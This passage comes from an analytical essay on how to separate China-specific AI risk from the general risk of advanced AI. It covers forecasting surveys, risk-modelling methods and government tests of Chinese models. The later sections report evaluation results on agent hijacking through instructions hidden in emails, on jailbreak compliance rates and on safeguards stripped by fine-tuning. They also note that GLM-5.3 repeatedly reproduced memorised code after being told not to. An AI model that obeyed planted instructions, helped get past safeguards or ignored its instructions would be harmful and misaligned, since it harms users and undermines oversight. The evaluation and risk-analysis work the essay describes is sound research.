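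Chinese military commentators made a similar complaint about American models in 2023, Remler reports. They argued that Western systems learn from data full of Western political values and could subtly influence their users. If the reference developer's model has the same values, the analysis counts this influence as part of the general risk and attributes none of it to the United States. An analyst should therefore specify how the reference model answers political questions, for instance that it sets out the main positions on a dispute, and judge both countries' models by that standard.

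Intelligence laws need more care because a law isn't a harm. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. One possible harm is that an intelligence service reads confidential code which a foreign company has sent to a model running in China. Suppose the chance of this over five years is 10% with a Chinese provider and 3% with the reference developer, whose government sometimes gets a court order. Seven points are then specific to China and three are general. (These values are invented, as are all those in the examples that follow.)

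The part of this risk specific to China comes from the breadth of the Chinese duty and, as Remler emphasises, the lack of any appeal to an independent court. The risk falls to almost nothing if the foreign company downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers, because its code then never goes to China. Chinese firms are still legally required to report software flaws to the authorities before publishing them, so the security services could learn how to exploit a model before its users know that anything is wrong.

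### Weak safeguards and open release

The risk from weak safeguards is harder to assign to one state because good safeguards also fail. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that leading American companies use several layers of monitoring and prevention against misuse, "with mixed success". Toner also said that these companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

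In a hypothetical case, 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack. The state's model, which runs only on its developer's servers, gives useful help to 40 of them, and the reference developer's model would have helped 15. Weak safeguards then account for 25 of the 40 cases, and the other 15 count as a risk of advanced AI in general.

If both developers publish their weights, users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new data. Perhaps 70 criminals then get help from the state's model and 65 from the reference developer's. The total danger is much greater, but the part due to the state's weaker safeguards falls from 25 successes to five. A country's poor refusal training therefore accounts for a smaller share of the harm once its models are open, so an analyst can't estimate the effects of safeguards and open release separately and then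 add them.

The test doesn't explain why the safeguards are weak. All 25 successes in the closed case count as state-specific, whether the cause is government policy or a young company's lack of money. That is enough to estimate the state's share, but not to support Remler's claim about the political system. Supporting that claim for safeguards would require comparing Chinese start-ups with start-ups of a similar size elsewhere. Remler also notes that Chinese regulations nominally require protections against biological misuse, yet no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for it. If companies are ignoring a rule, the political system may contribute by enforcing rules about biology less strictly than rules about politics. That explanation is plausible, but it differs from the claim that the party wants dangerous models in circulation.

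Whether the risks of open release count as China's depends even more on the choice of reference developer, since companies outside China also publish weights. Some of the danger would exist whatever the country of origin. CNAS (2026) describes the difficulty of auditing the global supply chain for AI software as a problem "not about China, but about AI as a technology". For example, a hospital that downloads a French model also has no sure way to find a hidden flaw in it.

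The number of copies may be more specific to China. According to the same CNAS commentary, Chinese models grew from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. The workload figures must be rough, because nobody can count what people run on their own machines. The Qwen3 family has 32 models, some small enough for a phone, whereas Remler says leading American developers offer a handful of large ones. If the reference developer publishes one or two models a year, the risk from the extra copies is state-specific.

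Even this is partly a response to other countries, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy and so give them a reason to build efficient models. Remler accepts that their efficiency "reflects necessity as much as choice", though he says cheap models also serve the party's interest in wide adoption. The risk still counts as Chinese under the test, since the reference developer wouldn't have made so many small models, but the United States helped to cause it. Wide release also isn't simply what Beijing wants, since Framework 2.0 expresses concern about the abuse of open-source models.

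### Distillation

The fullest American accusation of copying is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide who the customer is. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

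Experts dispute one of the most important details, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made this claim in July, as NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported, and the advisory repeats it. But Fable had been publicly available for only about two weeks when K3 came out. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said this was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that distillation mainly passes on a model's style, and that abilities like Fable's require reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward and takes a huge amount of computing power. Other researchers complained about the lack of evidence, as Shen (2026)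 reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

There is also evidence that Moonshot copied something. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Neither shows that Moonshot copied Fable in particular. Moonshot most likely distilled earlier Claude models and did much of the other work itself. It might also have used some Fable data in the last days of training, which would make the accusation about Fable true but much less important.

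The advisory also has a problem with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or they may have been careless with the period. The discrepancy is a reason not to base an estimate on the advisory's finer details, but it doesn't justify dismissing the whole document.

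Even if every accusation were true, the different harms would need to be counted separately. American companies lose money when a rival copies their work, but that is a different harm from a cyberattack. Copying adds to the risk of a cyberattack only to the extent that it gives criminals a capable model sooner. Suppose distillation lets them download a certain Chinese model in January 2027, six months earlier than they otherwise could, and each year of availability adds one percentage point to the risk of a deadly attack. By the end of 2030, the model would have added four points. Without distillation it would have added three and a half, so the copying accounts for half a point.

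The half point appears only in a comparison with a reference developer limited to what it could have built without copying. Even then, it is specific to China only if a typical developer wouldn't have distilled. According to Punto Informatico, Elon Musk has testified that his company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok and that the practice is common in the industry. If he is right, a realistic reference developer also copies to some extent, and only the unusual scale or secrecy of the Chinese campaigns is specific to China.

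Two further complaints about distillation belong under other headings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios said in April that distillation can strip away safeguards, though the ones he mentioned were meant to keep a model politically neutral and truthful. Just Security published an argument that copied abilities will flow into China's military and intelligence systems. An analyst should count any weak safeguards in a copied model once, with other weak safeguards, and count military use with other military uses. Otherwise the total could count the same attack twice, as a safeguards problem and as theft.

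### The same test on an American company

American companies also receive demands from their government. A 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to compel communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target, and companies can challenge orders there. A German engineer whose messages an agency collects usually won't find out. Independent courts are a real difference between the two countries, but they protect her less than they protect an American.

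In the earlier example, the chance that an intelligence service reads a foreign company's code was 10% with a Chinese provider and 3% with the reference developer. Suppose it is 4% with an American provider. The state-specific risk is then 7 percentage points for China and 1 for the United States. A stricter analyst might imagine a reference developer whose government never demands access to code, which would lower the reference risk to zero and raise the state-specific risks to 10 points and 4. The American figure quadruples, but China's is still 6 points higher. For a single pathway like this one, the gap between two states doesn't depend on the reference developer, as long as the analyst uses the same one for both.

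The test also applies to demands for more than data. If Washington ordered a company to remove a model's safeguards so that an agency could use the model for hacking, and the reference developer's government wouldn't have, the added risk would be specific to the United States even if the company had objected. The reported use of Claude in Iran suggests that the United States and China differ less in how readily they can enlist technology companies for military use than The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* claims. The article says that China can put its companies to work for its military tomorrow, whereas the United States must first pass a bill. Remler's narrower claim, that a Chinese company has neither the legal basis nor the political room to refuse, is more convincing. To estimate the effect, an analyst would need to know how often American companies refuse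 and what happens to them when they do.

Using the same reference developer for both states doesn't make the list of risks fair, and most of these cases began as American complaints. A Brazilian hospital might worry more about losing access to its AI. If it relies on a closed American model, an order from Washington to cut off foreign customers could stop the service overnight, whereas nobody can take back a Chinese model it has already downloaded. The Chinese company therefore poses less of this risk than a reference developer that keeps its models closed, so its state-specific risk is negative here.

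## Estimating the risk from advanced AI in general

The hospital examples used invented probabilities because nobody has good figures for the real ones. To estimate the real probabilities, an analyst can ask forecasters, model the steps that lead to a harm, or write scenarios and price them as an insurer would. All of these methods estimate the danger from AI as a whole, and that total is hard to divide among states.

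### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

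Experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that year.

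Another question concerned a far worse event, in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for two worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
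|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's main finding is that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which holds for the two later dates. The larger ratio for 2030 probably means little, because few people can reliably distinguish a 0.08% chance from a 0.2% chance.

The fivefold difference can't be attributed to faster progress alone, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between the US and China, which could itself raise the risk. The institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the extra risk. The slow-progress world also has plenty of AI, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk of having AI compared with having none.

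An overall estimate requires weighting the scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians from a different round. A critic also objected to how the institute presented the scenario question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). The panel has since forecast the timing of the rapid scenario in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so the weights may have changed.

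Another large survey produced much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices until 2030 (MIT FutureTech, *Severity likelihood heatmap*). They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

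If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. That is hard to reconcile with the 15% implied for 2031 by the institute's experts, especially since their event need only kill 50 people. The word "intangible" may explain some of the difference. Overlap between the risks probably explains more, since an AI-run attack on a power grid could count both as a dangerous capability and as a cyberattack. Axios puts the risk from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, so the overall chance could be about that or higher. The institute's estimate is more useful here because it concerns a single event, with thresholds in deaths and dollars.

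Estimates depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave a 75% chance of a malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the institute's, and one bad failure in a payment network might cross it.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

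Forecasters disagree widely about the worst outcomes, and discussion has done little to change that. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to Hadshar, they deliberated in four stages between June and October, a process designed to encourage accurate predictions. The experts and superforecasters still disagreed strongly about AI at the end.

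The institute tried again in 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts credited growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public rather than anything the sceptics had said.

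The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts. They also searched for events before 2030 that would bring them together. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap by 1.2 points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what has happened to animals since humans arrived. Their medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%, for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including very low human wellbeing. Some of the disagreement is therefore about timing and which outcomes count. The organisers picked people from opposite camps, so the gap is wider than one would expect between two ordinary experts.

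Public figures disagree even more. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* listed estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said 10% to 20%, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

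### Following one causal chain

An analyst who models how a harm would happen must at least state each step. Engineers call this kind of modeling probabilistic risk assessment. At a nuclear plant, they identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each, using records of past failures.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the method to general-purpose models. The assessor starts from features of the system, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of particular subjects, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Because failure records don't exist, the assessor chooses broad bands of likelihood, such as "between 1% and 10%", and of severity, and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

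The harm in the earlier comparison of three worlds was a cyberattack that uses AI and kills at least 100 people within ten years. A simple chain leading to such an attack has four steps. The bands here are invented.

| Step | Band | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use an AI model in a serious attempt on a hospital or utility | 10 to 100 attempts a year | Reported attacks, though failed attackers have no reason to report |
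| The attempt succeeds, and would have failed without the model | 1% to 10% of attempts | Tests on simulated networks, such as AISI's |
| The service stays down long enough to endanger lives | 5% to 50% of those successes | Records of past outages |
| At least 100 people die | 0.1% to 1% of those outages | Almost none |

Multiplying the lowest values gives a ten-year risk of 0.005%, and multiplying the highest gives about 40%. Each of the four bands spans a factor of ten, so the highest annual rate is ten thousand times the lowest. The extremes occur only if every step is at the same end of its band. If the steps are independent and each value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the ten-year risk is between about 0.06% and 4%. But the steps may well not be independent, since a region with poorly protected hospitals would probably attract more attempts and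 also take longer to recover from them.

Better data would narrow the bands, but data alone wouldn't solve a problem that Wisakanto and colleagues identify. Nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, the way engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers. An AI system might also find a route to harm that isn't on anyone's diagram. The four steps above, for instance, leave out an agent that breaks into a hospital without a criminal asking it to.

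States are easier to compare with the chain than with a survey. A developer's safeguards mainly affect the second step, because they determine how much help an attacker gets, so an analyst can recalculate that step for a different developer and keep the last two unchanged. A forecaster's single percentage can't be adjusted this way because it isn't broken into steps.

### Scenarios for insurers

An analyst who relied only on past disasters would assign no risk to anything that hadn't happened yet, and engineers can only model a danger that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for finding more of these dangers. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The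 teams repeat this regularly so that they can estimate the risk of some events nobody had previously imagined.

The underlying mathematics is standard in insurance. Total losses over a period are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one event. If the events arrive independently at a steady rate, the expected loss is that rate times the length of the period times the average loss. Suppose a certain kind of AI-driven blackout happens once in 200 years on average and costs $200 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the chance of at least one such blackout in ten years is about 5%.

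The American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In a 2024 exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. Insurers can do this fairly well because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But in the exercise as Carpenter and colleagues quote it, the government specified the attack and asked only for the losses. The precedent therefore supports estimates of damage much more than estimates of likelihood, which are harder to make for AI.

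The paper sensibly argues for keeping the two teams independent, because someone who has spent a month writing a vivid story about a blackout may find it too easy to believe. It also argues that detailed stories should restrain excessive pessimism, since a plot with implausible steps should get a low probability. It acknowledges that the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty, which is that nobody knows how much remains unimagined.

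The scenarios are also hard to add up. A bomb at one exact corner on one morning has almost no chance of happening, so that scenario has to stand for a class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that probabilities add up only when the events don't overlap. The probability that hackers use AI to shut down a grid can't simply be added to the probability that a Chinese model helps hackers shut down a grid, because the first already includes the second.

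### Whether such numbers are good enough for policy

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who led the earlier work on the marginal risk of open models, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that a probability can rest on past frequency, a well-tested theory, or judgement. Car insurers can count millions of past accidents, and astronomers have a theory of how asteroids move. Estimates of human extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't show that a person can judge a unique event with a very small probability.

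According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, changing how the institute asked about existential risk in a 2023 survey changed the answer 750,000-fold. This was mostly a problem with eliciting tiny probabilities, so it needn't affect a question whose answer is around 60%. But it could affect questions about extinction, where the answers might be tiny.

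Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely state a starting point. He argued that a published set of probabilities lets critics say where it seems too high or too low, even if everyone in the survey is wrong. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but not to put them into a cost-benefit calculation.

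Another reply is that we will learn over time who forecasts well, but so far there is little evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary, says that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters, who were also the less worried group, therefore seem to have forecast worse. But a score based only on things that happened favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. Predicting whether a model will pass a mathematics test is also a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people.

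The objection is much weaker for harms with a long record. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The same experts predicted $25 billion or $31 billion for 2026, so readers can soon begin to check the forecasts. Most of these losses would happen whether progress is slow or rapid, and only the $24 billion difference in 2031 is a rough guide to what faster progress would add.

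Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Careful people spent two months arguing about the risk and still finished at 0.12% and 20%, so no government should choose a policy because the figure is 5% rather than 1%. Governments still have reason to act. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered even their own low figures worryingly high, and testing a model before release is cheap enough to make sense under a wide range of estimates. Narayanan also seems to see some use in surveys of experts, since he is a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

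### How a state's risk gets counted twice

Even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't separate the risk one state adds from the risk of AI in general. Suppose an official takes the experts' forecast of a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress as the general risk. She reads elsewhere that Chinese AI adds one percentage point because of how China develops it, so she reports a total of 6%. But the experts were forecasting the real world, where DeepSeek and Alibaba exist and the Chinese army uses AI. Their 5% already includes China's point, so the total is 5% and the general risk is 4%.

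Subtracting China's part from the total risk gives the general risk only if both estimates come from the same person or the same model. Two experts may both put the total risk at 5%, though one thinks China adds nothing and the other thinks it adds three percentage points. If a panel puts the total at 5%, but the estimate of China's part comes from a pessimist who puts the total at 30% and China's part at six points, subtraction gives a general risk of -1%.

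The same kind of error occurs between causes. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of various disasters and noted that one of its categories overlapped with the AI category, and that its forecasters weren't sure whether wars caused by AI belonged there. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it will become involved in almost every catastrophe. On that view, a nuclear war that begins with a mistaken AI warning would be an AI catastrophe, a nuclear catastrophe and, if the warning system were Chinese, part of China's risk, so an analyst who added those three estimates would count the war three times.

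### Asking about one country's developers

Forecasters could separate the risk from one state's AI development from the risk of advanced AI in general if asked the right conditional questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding informative conditional questions. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked which earlier events would greatly change that estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened and if it didn't.

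Each question received a value of information, which is high when the event is fairly likely and would change the forecast a lot. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The highest-ranked question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. The ranking is tentative because there were only eight forecasters, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that the method takes a lot of work.

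For a country, the event might be that developers in country X have the most capable models at the end of 2030. The rule connecting the answers is

P(catastrophe) = P(X leads) × P(catastrophe if X leads) + P(X doesn't lead) × P(catastrophe if X doesn't lead)

In an invented example, X has a 20% chance of leading, and the risk is 6% if it leads and 4.75% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then (0.2 × 6%) + (0.8 × 4.75%) = 1.2% + 3.8% = 5%. This divides the forecaster's own 5% estimate without counting any risk twice, and she expects the risk to be 1.25 percentage points higher if X leads than if it doesn't.

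Those 1.25 points still aren't the state-specific risk of X, because a Chinese lead would probably also mean that American chip controls had failed and that the race was close. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* expects any Chinese lead to be narrow, with both sides racing. Much of the extra risk might therefore come from the close race, and that part would be just as large if the United States led by a month. A better pair of questions would keep the size of the lead the same and change only the country, for instance "if Chinese developers lead by three to six months" and "if American developers lead by three to six months".

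Conditioning on which state leads is also wrong for estimating the dangers of open release, because they don't depend on being first. The question should instead be about the practices themselves, such as what the risk would be if X's developers followed the reference developer's release policy from January 2027. This comes closest to the comparison that defines state-specific risk, but X's developers will probably never adopt that policy, in which case nobody could score the answers. Questions about who leads can be scored if the condition comes true, but they don't separate the effects of different causes.

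People who agree on the proportion by which a Chinese lead raises the risk can still disagree about the increase in percentage points, because their estimates of the overall risk differ. If everyone in the 2023 project had agreed that a Chinese lead raises the risk by a quarter, the increase would be 0.03 percentage points for the median sceptic and five percentage points for the median member of the concerned group.

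No forecasting panel or tournament appears to have published answers to such a question, although individuals have guessed what a Chinese lead would mean. The nearest examples don't isolate one country's AI. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, which a security think tank produced with Metaculus, asked professional forecasters whether "the U.S. and/or China" would put neural networks into their nuclear command systems before 2028, so a "yes" could mean either country or both. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That estimate covers harm in those countries regardless of where the AI was developed.

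The market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, does cover whose AI would be to blame. Its handful of traders put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, and the listed answers include no Chinese company. Several answers can be correct at once, so the probabilities add up to 365%.

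## Testing the models a state's developers release

An evaluator can give a Chinese model and an American model the same task and compare the results, whereas forecasters have to guess how a country's AI differs from everyone else's. Most of this work comes from AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST.

Tests of these models cover what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it answers political questions. A capability score alone can't show state-specific risk, because the reference developer is defined as having the same capability as the state. It mostly helps estimate the ordinary contribution. Results on safeguards and political answers can show state-specific risk, but only if the American models in the test fairly represent the reference developer, and often they don't.

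### Capability: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its cyber skills and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns points for each milestone it reaches. K3 scored 32.2% and Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the highest milestone, control of the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it for none.

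The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had used before. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out, so the ratio of two models' step counts doesn't measure their relative ability. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

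The simulated network also has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Some hospitals have networks like that, so the result matters for the absolute risk even though K3 came far behind.

CAISI combines results from different tests by a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

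P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 on the same tasks, so it solves about 91% of them. The Decoder incorrectly described this as a tenfold rise in the probability of success, which would take it from 50% to 500%. K3's score is less certain than the other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

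Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

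Two private tests seem to conflict on how capable GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own Mythos model. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of American model for comparison. Anthropic announced the preview version of Mythos about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so a near tie fits NIST's estimate quite well. Astra is newer and was tested on a different set of scenarios.

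Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the successes. In a test of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The test's rules allowed this, but a model that remembers a flaw may be bad at finding new ones. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Neither result is much evidence about China in particular unless American models do these things less often on the same tests.

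CAISI tries to deal with memorisation by writing tests it doesn't publish. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a private test of translating programs from one language to another, in which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the scores were 75.3% and 87.1%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 was very slightly ahead. Z.ai had claimed its model was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI replied that on the private test GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. An analyst who wants to match Chinese and American models by capability should probably give most weight to the private results.

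At least one private test favours a Chinese model over an American one. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. This result makes it harder to accept The Decoder's suggestion that K3 scored poorly on cyber tests because Moonshot had distilled Claude, whose filters block advanced requests for help with attacks and so keep those skills out of the copied data. If Z.ai also distilled Claude, as some people allege, its model got good cyber skills from somewhere else.

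All these results are out of date. Ahmed wrote that by late November the leading model was Claude Fable 5.2 and the leading Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. They scored 65 and 47 on an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis.

### What "12 times more likely" compares

Remler's most striking number came from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

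NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports on what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. In a simulated office, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models that CAISI tested.

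The victim of a hijacking is the person using the agent, so the result is relevant to a hospital's risk if its staff use a DeepSeek agent to sort their email. It doesn't measure how much DeepSeek helps a criminal who attacks the hospital. NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates behind the ratio.

CAISI used a different test, called jailbreaking, to measure help for criminals. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This ratio is also about 12 to 1, so the two results are easy to confuse.

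The hijacking result applies to one company's models in September 2025, not to Chinese models in general. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of the attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks suited to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Within ten months of the earlier result, one Chinese company had a model that resisted all the public attacks, so the weakness was probably due more to priorities or money than to China's political system.

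GLM-5.2's other safeguards were mixed. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests CAISI sent it, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which are requests for an attack with no stated intent to harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

GLM-5.3 seems to have done worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows Claude's defences better than outsiders do. Irregular, which sells its services to AI companies but doesn't make a rival model, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

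### Safeguards on and off

Besides training a closed model to refuse, its developer usually runs separate filters on its servers that block dangerous requests and answers. A downloaded model comes without those filters.

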